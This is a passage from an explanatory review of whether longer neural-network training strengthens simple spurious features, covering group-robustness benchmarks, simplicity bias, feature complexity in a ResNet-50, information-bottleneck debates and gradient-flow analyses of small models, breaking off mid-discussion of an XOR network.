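# When longer training strengthens simple spurious features in neural networks

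## Spurious features, simple features and late training

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. Standard training minimises the average loss over the whole training set, usually in repeated passes called epochs. This procedure does not specify which property of an example should determine the label. If most seabirds in the training photographs have water behind them, a network can lower its loss by recognising the bird, the water, or both.

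The shape of the bird is a core feature, meaning a pattern that determines the label wherever the model is used. The water is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where the model will be used later. One might expect longer training to correct a reliance on shortcuts. A network that relies on the background still gets the exceptions wrong, and further training should reduce the loss from those errors by making the network use the bird's shape as well.

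There is also evidence that further training can strengthen a simple spurious feature instead of weakening it. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) derived that, for small networks on one family of datasets, the bias towards simple features "intensifies during later training stages". The derivation relies on one assumption, which they checked by experiment. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that when exceptions to the shortcut are vanishingly rare, the shortcut keeps growing and suppresses the core feature. In their simulations with more exceptions, the network learned the core feature but also kept the shortcut.

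### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs: 450 of waterbirds on water, 50 of waterbirds on land, 50 of landbirds on water and 450 of landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background will label every photograph with water in it "waterbird" and every other photograph "landbird". Its average accuracy is 90%, but it misclassifies all 100 photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

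The two groups of 450, where background and label agree, are the majority groups, and the two groups of 50, where they disagree, are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 0%. A classifier that scored 85% in all four groups would have lower average accuracy but would be far more useful on a new coastline.

The minority share p is the fraction of training examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. On test data with the same mix, a network that uses only the shortcut has an average accuracy of 1 − p. At p = 0.05, a network could therefore reach 95% average accuracy without learning anything about birds. Random guessing between two labels gets about half of every group right, so a worst-group accuracy well under 50% suggests systematic error rather than random guessing.

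### Four benchmarks

Much of the experimental evidence comes from four datasets.

| Benchmark | Input | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Photograph of a bird | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CelebA | Photograph of a celebrity's face | Blond or not blond | Gender |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity |
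| MultiNLI | Pair of sentences | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the artificial Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. They matched 95% of each kind of bird to its usual background, which fixes p at 0.05. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The reported average weights the groups by their training proportions.

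The rare groups in the other three datasets come from the data as collected, since these datasets were not built around a shortcut. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. In the MultiNLI split made by Sagawa and colleagues, 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that follows from the first despite containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

CelebA has only one small group, blond men, rather than two large and two small groups. As LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, men and women are nearly balanced among the faces that are not blond. The shortcut therefore works in one direction, because being male is evidence against blond hair but being female is only weak evidence about hair color.

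CivilComments exists in two versions, and their worst-group figures are not comparable. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, records eight identities separately (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), so its groups overlap when a comment mentions several. LaBonte and colleagues used a version that merges all eight into one yes-or-no feature, which leaves four groups.

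### Simplicity bias and two opposite expectations

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn and use simple features before, or instead of, complex ones. There is no single measure of simplicity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used the time gradient-based training takes to learn the feature. For Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, a simpler feature has less noise relative to its strength. These measures often agree on easy cases, such as comparing colour with shape, but they can disagree.

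The bias is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on images of handwritten digits that contained a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it favoured the digit. Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough.

The words "before, or instead of" in the definition cover two different predictions about long training. If the network merely learns simple features first, a longer run should add the core feature, but if simple features keep it from learning others, a longer run may add nothing. Just Train Twice, which picks out likely minority examples from the errors of a briefly trained network, relies on the network learning the shortcut first.

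Qiu and colleagues give good evidence for the optimistic reading. They trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten entries (the core feature), and the product of four other entries was a shortcut that agreed with the label on 90% of examples. The network followed the shortcut at first and the core feature later. It took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or when the shortcut disagreed with the label on a smaller share p of examples, but even at p = 0.01 it eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

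Shah and colleagues found an extreme form of crowding out. One of their datasets had a single simple coordinate, on which one threshold separates the classes, and many complex ones, on which the classes alternate in five bands. Any one coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they scrambled some of them, replacing their values with values drawn independently of the label. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The complex features were learnable, since networks trained without the simple coordinate learned them and scored 100%.

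Whether the shortcut has exceptions doesn't fully explain the difference. In that dataset the shortcut is never wrong (p is zero), so a network that has mastered it has no errors left to learn from. But Shah and colleagues also ran a noisy version in which the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex coordinate still predicted all of them, and the networks still relied on the simple coordinate. They reached 98% accuracy or more on the training data and about 95% on new data, which suggests that they fitted many of the exceptions individually instead of learning the general rule that would have explained them.

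A network can memorise exceptions only if it sees the same examples repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues drew fresh examples throughout their main experiments, as did LaBonte and Muthukumar, so in their work a longer run also means more data. On Waterbirds, a longer run repeats the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description once the rule is known. For a small dataset, a crude rule plus a list of exceptions is the shorter description. As the data grow, so does the list, until a more complex rule makes the total description shorter. More epochs on the same data do not lengthen the list. Their theory also allows the reverse case, in which extra data leads a network to pick up complex cues that are unreliable.

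So the optimistic expectation is best supported when new kinds of exceptions keep appearing during training. In practice, networks usually train repeatedly on a small, fixed set of exceptions, where the expectation has less support.

### What "strengthen" can mean

A spurious feature can become easier to decode from the network's activations. Researchers measure this by freezing the network and fitting a simple linear classifier, or probe, to its activations. They measure reliance, which is how much the network's output depends on the feature, on examples where the features conflict. The network can also misclassify more minority examples, which lowers worst-group accuracy.

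A toy calculation shows that a network's reliance on a shortcut, its accuracy on minority examples and a probe's ability to read the features need not change together. Let the network's output be 3 × core + s × shortcut, where each feature is +1 or −1 and the sign of the output gives the predicted label. The margin, which measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary, is 3 + s for majority examples and 3 − s for minority ones. If s grows from 1 to 2.9 during late training, reliance on the shortcut nearly triples, but the network still classifies every minority example correctly. At s = 3.1 it gets all of them wrong. A probe could read both features perfectly throughout.

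Trained networks show the same separation. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the shortcut usually stayed decodable long after the output had switched to relying on the core feature. It faded only when it was weakly predictive, at a minority share of around 0.4.

The result can also depend on the probe. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an image network for 256 epochs on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, where each digit always appeared with the same class of object. They then measured how well a probe could identify the object when digits and objects no longer matched. A probe with a mild penalty on large weights did about 8 percentage points worse at epoch 256 than at epoch 64. A probe without the penalty did no worse, but it needed weights roughly 50 times larger. The network therefore still encoded the object at epoch 256, but much more weakly than the digit.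 Whether this counts as forgetting depends on how the features will be used. Someone adapting the network to a new task with little data would notice the loss.

Errors on minority examples can rise for reasons largely unrelated to the shortcut's strength. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they balanced the classes by showing examples of the rare class more often. They believe the networks overfitted to the few minority examples they kept seeing, which could happen without any change in how much the networks relied on the shortcut.

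### What "late" can mean

The most common marker is the point where average validation accuracy, measured on held-out data resembling the training set, levels off. Many practitioners stop training there. But the average can be a poor guide to what is still changing. On CelebA, the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.6% after a short run and 94.8% at convergence, while its worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 41.1%. On Waterbirds, the average rose from 93.8% to 97.3% and worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0%. Longer training helped the worst group on both datasets, contrary to the claim, although accuracy on blond men, the worst group in CelebA, stayed below 50%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (66.0% and 65.7%).

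Another marker is the point where training error reaches zero. Training can continue past this point because the usual loss keeps falling as margins grow. Tsoy and Konstantinov's strongest theoretical result concerns the mathematical limit of this later period, which they distinguish from neural collapse, in which the final-layer features of each class draw together at the end of training. LaBonte and colleagues also trained to very low loss, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps. Their language models never fitted MultiNLI perfectly, so they never reached zero training error on that benchmark.

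The third usage refers to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Many schedules cut the rate sharply at a few fixed points, and "late" then means after the last cut. The last cut can come before or after either of the other two markers, and a schedule that lowers the rate smoothly doesn't have one.

Published studies differ in what they measure and in the training conditions under which they measure it. Tsoy and Konstantinov tracked what a probe could recover up to the end of a fixed run. LaBonte and colleagues counted errors on the worst group at near-zero loss. Qiu and colleagues tracked both decodability and reliance on a stream of new examples, with no fixed training set to fit. Because of these differences, two studies can report opposite results without contradicting each other.

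## An image classifier whose most important features became simpler

Most of the experiments described so far began with a shortcut that the researchers had chosen or planted. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) instead extracted thousands of features from an ordinary image classifier and measured how complex each one was and how much it mattered to the output. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple.

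The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 90 epochs, it classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly.

### Finding and scoring the features

The penultimate layer, the last one before the output, has 2,048 channels. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, because networks can represent more features than they have channels. Fel and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as a sum of building blocks, each in an amount of zero or more. They fitted ten building blocks per class, or 10,000 in all. In their study, a feature is the amount of one building block in an image. When they rebuilt the activations from these features alone, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same,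 so the features omit little that affects the output.

To score a feature's complexity, they fitted a linear probe at each of n layers and measured how much of the feature's variation the probe could predict. This quantity, R², runs from 0 to 1. For a feature with a variance of 1, the complexity score is one minus the average:

K = 1 − (R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²) / n

If probes can read a grass feature with an R² of 0.9 at all 16 blocks of the network, the average R² is 0.9 and the score is 0.1. If probes can read a whisker feature only at the last four blocks, with an R² of 0.8, the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A high score therefore means a complex feature, and the appendix defines 0 as simple and 1 as complex. One sentence in the paper could suggest the opposite because it describes features with a higher score as readily accessible.

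The scores match intuition fairly well. Sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks scored as simple, while ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs scored as complex.

Importance is easier to calculate, because the output score for a class is a weighted sum of the features. A feature's contribution to the score is its amount in the image times its weight, and its importance is its average absolute contribution. A feature that lowers the score for a class can therefore be as important as one that raises it.

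### What changed over 90 epochs

Complex features took longer to appear. Fel and colleagues took 10,000 features from the finished network and tested how well a probe could read each one from the penultimate layer at earlier epochs. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it appeared was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing. This comparison covers only features present at epoch 90, so it would miss a shortcut that the network learned in the first few epochs and then lost.

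The link between simplicity and importance also took time to form. At epoch 1, the network's features were fairly simple on average, but the important ones were spread over the whole range of complexity. At epoch 90, the important features were clearly simpler than the rest.

Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at each epoch to follow the change during training. The average complexity of the whole set rose quickly and then levelled off, while the average for the most important 1% fell. They describe this as sedimentation, in which important features settle into earlier layers and the rest of the network builds on them.

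Each epoch has its own top 1% of features, so the set at epoch 10 may differ from the set at epoch 90. The average would fall if the whisker feature became readable at an earlier block, or if the grass feature replaced it in the top 1%. These are very different events for anyone worried about shortcuts, but the averages don't distinguish between them.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that features do move between layers. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, extracted features at every layer and many checkpoints, and matched them by which images activated them. Most features that moved went to earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. Never more than 4% moved deeper. Järve and colleagues consider this consistent with the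 ResNet-50 result, but most of the movement happened early in the run and little remained at the end. They did not measure importance, so it is unclear whether the features that moved were influential. They also found no relation between a feature's movement and whether it was specific to one class.

Part of the trend in the ResNet-50 may come from the scores themselves. The complexity score relies on the assumption that each layer presents information in the form that a linear probe reads best. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly false early in training, when the network represents some features in a more complicated way than it needs to. Their importance score favours features that occur often, which they mention as a possible explanation for the sedimentation. The full complexity formula also multiplies each R² by the feature's variance, which they expect to be around 1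 or less. A feature that is rarely active could have a low variance and so look complex, and its rarity would also make it look unimportant.

### The comparison with a search for shorter programs

Fel and colleagues compare the network to Leonid Levin's search procedure, which finds a short, fast program that produces a given sequence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Levin's version adds the logarithm of the program's running time, which makes the quantity computable. His search adds longer and longer programs to a pool, runs all of them one step at a time, and returns the first one that produces the sequence.

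In the comparison, the layers needed to compute a feature correspond to the program. A feature that a probe can read at block 5 needs a shorter program than one it can read only at block 15. Evidence from the network's skip connections, which copy a block's input to its output, makes the comparison more plausible. For the 100 simplest features, the copied signal held nearly all the information from about the third block on. The 100 most complex features built up gradually through both the copied signal and the new computation in each block.

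The analogy describes the result better than it explains it. Levin's search tries short programs early and stops at the first success, whereas the network seems to have used longer computations for its important features at first and shortened them later. The network also runs all its layers on every image, so making a feature available earlier saves no time. The ordinary training loss does not directly reward early availability, and Fel and colleagues did not identify what caused it.

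### From simple features to spurious ones

This is not direct evidence that longer training strengthens shortcuts. The network ended up giving more weight to simple features, and grass and watermarks are simple while whiskers are complex. But Fel and colleagues did not label any feature as spurious. They measured importance on ordinary images, where a cow and the grass under it usually appear together, and did not test images that separate the two, such as a cow on a beach.

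A core feature can also become simpler in their sense. Suppose probes can eventually read the whisker feature from block 9 onwards instead of block 13. Its complexity score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the feature still detects whiskers. The network might even recognise cats more reliably, since it would have more layers left in which to combine whiskers with other evidence.

Some details in the paper's appendix count against the pessimistic reading. On a map of the 10,000 features, grass, waves and poor image quality formed separate groups, which Fel and colleagues describe as supporting features. They describe the animal features as the more predictive ones that drive classification, even though these tend to be complex. Removing the most complex features step by step also noticeably reduced accuracy, although each had little influence alone. Fel and colleagues compare this to earlier findings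 that seemingly unimportant parts of a network can help it with rare examples. If the same holds here, a low importance score would be weak evidence that the network has stopped using a core feature on minority examples.

A preference for simple features might be useful in one situation and harmful in another. When Fel and colleagues added random noise to the images, the complex features changed more than the simple ones. A classifier that relies on simple features could therefore cope better with a grainy photograph, but it would not be better protected against a change of background.

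A single run with one learning-rate schedule also can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of smaller steps. The learning rate started at 0.7 and fell to a tenth of its previous value at epochs 30, 60 and 80, so the last ten epochs used steps a thousand times smaller than the first thirty. The noise that comes with large steps can push a network towards simpler solutions, an effect known as stochastic collapse. Fel and colleagues say that finding the cause would require varying the learning rate and weight decay. Their 90 epochs are also a normal length of training for ImageNet, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when training continues well beyond that point.

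The result is still relevant because it shows that a realistic network relied increasingly on simple features during training. To connect the result to shortcuts, researchers would have to identify which features track the background and measure their influence on conflicting images at several checkpoints.

### Fitting, then compression

A more favourable interpretation of late simplification is that the network is throwing away detail it does not need. This interpretation comes from information bottleneck theory, which describes a hidden layer by how much information it holds about the input and how much it holds about the label. A good representation keeps the information about the label and as little else as possible. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks trained in two phases,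 first fitting the labels and then gradually losing information about the input. Supporters of the theory expected this compression to help with new data.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, describe the later phase of training as a useful kind of forgetting. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 96. Training error almost vanished after about 5,000 steps, and around then the network's information about the input began to fall. Test accuracy reached its maximum only at about 100,000 steps, a delay known as grokking. This supports the idea that a network can improve long after it has fitted its training data. But the task had no planted shortcut, and the details worth forgetting were specific to individual training examples.

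Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks go through a compression phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the disagreement. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are used in ResNet-50. But Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found compression with ReLU when the input mixed relevant and irrelevant information. The networks without a compression phase still generalised well, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025).

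A large part of the difficulty is measuring information. In a network with continuous inputs and no randomness, the true mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite, so common estimates largely reflect how tightly the activations cluster. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues studied about 500 trained models with added noise, which makes the mutual information finite, in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026). Low mutual information with the input did not reliably go with tight clusters for each class, and some training settings reversed the relation.

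Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1, in layers small enough to measure reliably. They trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each. In most of their experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum, so compression was common, but its link with accuracy varied widely. The rank correlation between accuracy and retained information ranged from −0.76 for one network design on handwritten digits, where more compressed networks did better, to +0.86 for another design on pictures of clothing, where they did worse. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that compression can remove either irrelevant detail or information that the task needs.

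Results from larger models are also mixed. Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in OLMo2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, during its initial training. Its representations expanded and then slowly compressed as the loss levelled off, while smaller models compressed poorly. Across six families of language models, those closer to the theoretical optimum scored better on benchmarks. This correlation is the best recent evidence for the favourable view, but it comes from comparing finished models that differ in many other ways.

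*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the reverse order in a transformer trained on artificial facts. The share of activation energy in the largest 5% of coordinates rose from 27.5% to almost 32% by about step 1,300, then fell back to 27.8% by step 5,000 while accuracy held at around 75%. On this measure, late training spread the representation out. Both patterns can occur in one network. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), very long fine-tuning of a language model reduced the number of dimensions used by the middle layers and greatly increased it near the output.

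Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, found that activations followed no standard course during training in 4,084 small synthetic runs. The activations kept using many directions in 43% of runs, stayed confined to a few in 26%, and were stuck in essentially one direction in 27%, usually from the start. They collapsed and then recovered in only 5% of runs, but those runs were the most likely to reach a very low training loss. Each run had just 32 training examples, so the result is better evidence about successful fitting than about generalisation.

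Even perfect compression would not determine what happens to a shortcut. Under the theory, information is irrelevant when it does not help predict the training label, but a shortcut does help. If two labels are equally common and the shortcut fails equally often for both, then with a minority share of p = 0.05 it provides about 0.71 of the one bit needed to identify the label.

Suppose a network has fitted every training photograph in Waterbirds, and its last hidden layer keeps only one bit per image, "waterbird" or "landbird". Nothnagel and Geiger saw something close to this in a digit classifier whose last hidden layer ended with roughly one pattern per digit. The Waterbirds network could have computed its bit from the bird's shape, or from the background plus a memorised list of exceptions. Both solutions keep exactly the same information about the input and the label on the training images,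 so they are equally well compressed according to the theory. But only the network that uses the bird's shape would correctly classify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

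## Two small models in which the fate of a shortcut can be calculated

A network can fit the training labels using either the bird's shape or the background plus memorised exceptions, so what it learns depends on how its weights change during training. Nobody can calculate these changes for a ResNet-50, but in very small models a few equations describe them.

The simpler model is a linear classifier with two inputs. Its weight on the shortcut never stops growing, but its relative dependence on the shortcut keeps falling. The other is a small neural network that must combine two inputs to compute the core feature. A strong shortcut can make this network learn the core feature later, and the minority share p largely determines how much later.

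### A linear classifier with one core feature and one shortcut

Suppose each example has two inputs, a core feature and a shortcut, and that both inputs and the label are either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut equals the label except in a fraction p of the examples, the minority. The classifier multiplies the core feature by a weight c and the shortcut by a weight s, adds the products and predicts the sign of the sum. The margin is then c + s for majority examples and c − s for minority examples.

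Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, solved this model exactly for the exponential loss, which charges exp(−margin) for each example. (They write p for the majority share, so p and 1 − p trade places in their formulas.) The average loss is

L = (1 − p) exp(−(c + s)) + p exp(−(c − s))

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Each weight changes in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the slope:

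dc/dt = (1 − p) exp(−(c + s)) + p exp(−(c − s))

ds/dt = (1 − p) exp(−(c + s)) − p exp(−(c − s))

Both groups push the core weight up. The majority also pushes the shortcut weight up, while the minority pushes it down. Adding the two equations leaves an equation for the majority margin alone, and subtracting them leaves one for the minority margin alone:

d(c + s)/dt = 2(1 − p) exp(−(c + s))

d(c − s)/dt = 2p exp(−(c − s))

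A quantity m that starts at zero and grows at the rate k exp(−m) satisfies exp(m) = 1 + kt. If both weights start at zero, it follows that

c + s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

c − s = ln(1 + 2pt)

Half the sum of these two lines is the core weight, and half the difference is the shortcut weight. For p = 0.01, they take the following values:

| Time t | Core weight c | Shortcut weight s | Ratio s/c | Majority margin | Minority margin |
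|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 0.89 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 0.43 | 7.59 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.20 | 2.30 | 0.19 | 14.50 | 9.90 |

Whether longer training strengthens the shortcut here depends on the measure. Flipping the shortcut changes the output by 2s, which rises from 2.9 to 4.6, so reliance grows in absolute terms. Relative to the core weight, reliance falls by almost four fifths. Worst-group accuracy does not change, because the minority margin is positive from the first instant.

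The ratio s/c matters when conditions change. If new photographs showed the bird less clearly, so that the core feature had only half its usual strength, the classifier would get a minority example right only if c/2 were larger than s, which means s/c below 0.5. It would fail at t = 10 and succeed at t = 1,000.

The equations also explain why the shortcut weight levels off. At the start, the majority supplies 99% of the total push on the weights. Its margin grows faster, however, so its loss shrinks faster, and by t = 1,000 the 1% of minority examples account for 49% of the remaining loss. The two pushes on s would cancel exactly at

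s = ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

which is 2.30 for p = 0.01. The weight approaches this value from below and never passes it. (Nagarajan and colleagues print the limit without the factor of a half, a slip that cancels out of their final bound.) Nothing in later training pushes the shortcut back down. The ratio falls only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t.

### Why the shortcut fades so slowly

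The ratio tends to zero because of a general property of gradient descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. They proved that, with small enough steps and a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

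An example with margin m contributes exp(−m) to the exponential loss, so an example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins therefore determine nearly all of the change in the weights, and that change increases their margins.

In the two-input model, the maximum-margin solution must satisfy c + s ≥ 1 and c − s ≥ 1. The shortest vector that does so is c = 1, s = 0, which ignores the shortcut. The minority share does not affect this solution, since a thousand copies of an example impose the same condition as one. It affects only how long the classifier takes to approach it.

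That can be a very long time. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance from the limiting direction usually shrinks only as 1/ln t, although the training loss falls much faster, as 1/t. In the two-input model, the ratio s/c drops to 0.1 at about t = 98,000 if p is 0.1, and at about t = 48 billion if p is 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the number of steps would be ten times t.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of failure a statistical skew. The classifier learns the shortcut in its first steps, when all examples have about the same loss and the majority outweighs the minority. By the time the minority matters more, the gradients are tiny. They proved a similar bound for linear classifiers with many core inputs. The ratio again shrinks as 1/ln t, and it shrinks more slowly when the shortcut is more reliable.

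To look for the same effect in neural networks, they built a dataset in which only the proportions were skewed. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. For the skewed version, they duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, so any difference between networks trained on the two versions would have to come from the path of training. Networks trained on the skewed version relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. The digit networks trained for 50 epochs and the photograph networks for 200, so the experiment shows that the skew matters within a normal run, but not how much of its effect a far longer run would remove.

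The classifier approaches the maximum margin slowly, so it may still be improving when the training loss is already close to zero. This is sometimes a reason to train longer, but the benefit was small in the example that Soudry and colleagues give. Their image network had a training error of 0.07% at epoch 400, and its validation error then fell from 9.1% to 8.9% by epoch 4,000.

### When the limit itself uses the shortcut

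Longer training helps only if the maximum-margin solution does not rely on the shortcut. On more realistic data that solution may rely on it, because a classifier can handle the examples that contradict the shortcut without giving it up. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

Their argument starts from an experiment on images of handwritten digits. They represented each image with 50,000 random features and computed the maximum-margin classifier for training sets of different sizes. The classifier's weight vector grew longer as the number of training examples increased. Fitting the minority examples therefore takes a much shorter vector than fitting the majority examples, because there are far fewer of them.

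Suppose that fitting all training examples from the core inputs takes a weight vector of length 10, while fitting only the minority takes a vector of length 2, which also leaves no majority example on the wrong side. If the classifier gives the shortcut a weight of 1, the shortcut alone gives majority examples the required margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. The core inputs must then add 2 to the minority margins, which doubles the length of their vector from 2 to 4. The combined vector has a length of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. Because this is shorter than 10, the maximum-margin solution cannot use the core inputs alone.

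The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the shortcut weight. If the shortcut has weight s, the core inputs must still supply a margin of at least 1 − s for the majority. If the majority alone also needs a length of about 10, supplying that margin takes a length of at least 10(1 − s). This cannot exceed 4.1, so the shortcut weight is at least 0.59. A majority example with a margin of exactly 1 would fall to −0.18 if its shortcut flipped, and the classifier would get it wrong.

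Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued shortcut to the digit data and reversed it at test time. The accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier fell steadily as the training correlation became stronger, even though the core inputs were enough to separate the training data. In this situation, further training brings the classifier closer to a solution that depends on the shortcut.

However, a positive shortcut weight does not always cause errors. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) support this objection with an example where the weight is positive but test accuracy is 100%. They also object that the earlier analysis does not separate the use of core features from the use of noise. In their own model, core features and noise are separate inputs, and the classifier does worse than guessing on minority examples.

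The model adds 298 inputs to the two-input classifier, all random numbers unrelated to the label. The core input is again ±1 and always correct. The shortcut input is ±10 and wrong in a tenth of the training examples (p = 0.1). Puli and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data, with a loss of around one billionth. On new data where the shortcut was wrong nine times out of ten, its accuracy was below 40%. It classified about 90% of the new examples correctly when the shortcut was right, but only about 30% when the shortcut was wrong.

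The classifier had fitted the minority training examples through their noise. If the noise weights are proportional to the noise values of one such example, that example's margin rises in proportion to 298, the number of noise inputs. For any other example the noise values mostly cancel, and the margin typically changes only in proportion to √298, or about 17. The classifier can therefore correct one minority example with little effect on the others. The shortcut input is also ten times as large as the core input, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. As a result, a weight vector that combines a small shortcut weight with some memorised noise can be shorter than one that uses the core weight alone.

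Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small enough, the shortcut input is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs compared with the minority. The theorem does not specify its constants and requires a minority share below a tenth, so the experiment, with p = 0.1, is at the boundary of what it covers. The theorem does not require more weights than training examples, a condition that other researchers had often blamed for reliance on shortcuts.

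Without the 298 noise inputs, the maximum-margin solution would again ignore the shortcut, even with the shortcut input at ±10, because only the core feature could then correct the exceptions. The core feature is as simple as the shortcut in this model, since each is a single input. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias explains what a network learns first, but not why it later fails to learn a more predictive feature, which they attribute to the preference for large margins.

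Puli and colleagues tested this account by changing the loss. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas relying on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples. They proved that, in their model with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must ignore both the shortcut and the noise. They then tried four losses that penalise overly large margins. All four improved worst-group accuracy over standard training, from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9% on CivilComments, and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA.

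These gains are consistent with growing margins doing harm in real networks too. But they are based on only two runs per method, and the two runs of standard training on CelebA differed widely. Puli and colleagues also used group labels on the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they chose by class-balanced average accuracy instead, the new losses still beat standard training on all three benchmarks.

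### A network that must combine two inputs

In both linear models, the core feature is a single input that the classifier can use immediately. A bird's shape is more like a pattern that the network must first put together from many pixels. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied one of the simplest such patterns, the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. Each example has d inputs of ±1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither input alone predicts the label. The third input is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a fraction p of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

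The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. Four units can compute the label perfectly. Two respond to the difference between the first two inputs and raise the output, and the other two respond to the sum of those inputs and lower it. Training must adjust the weights on both inputs together to find these units.

Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, without the shortcut, ordinary training on the logistic loss learns the XOR label from a number of examples not much larger than d (d times a power of log d). LaBonte and Muthukumar studied runs of about that length with the shortcut present, drawing fresh examples at every step.

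In a very short first phase of training, each unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight. For example, a unit that raises the output comes to respond positively to the shortcut. If its shortcut weight is negative at random initialization, training pushes that weight up through zero.

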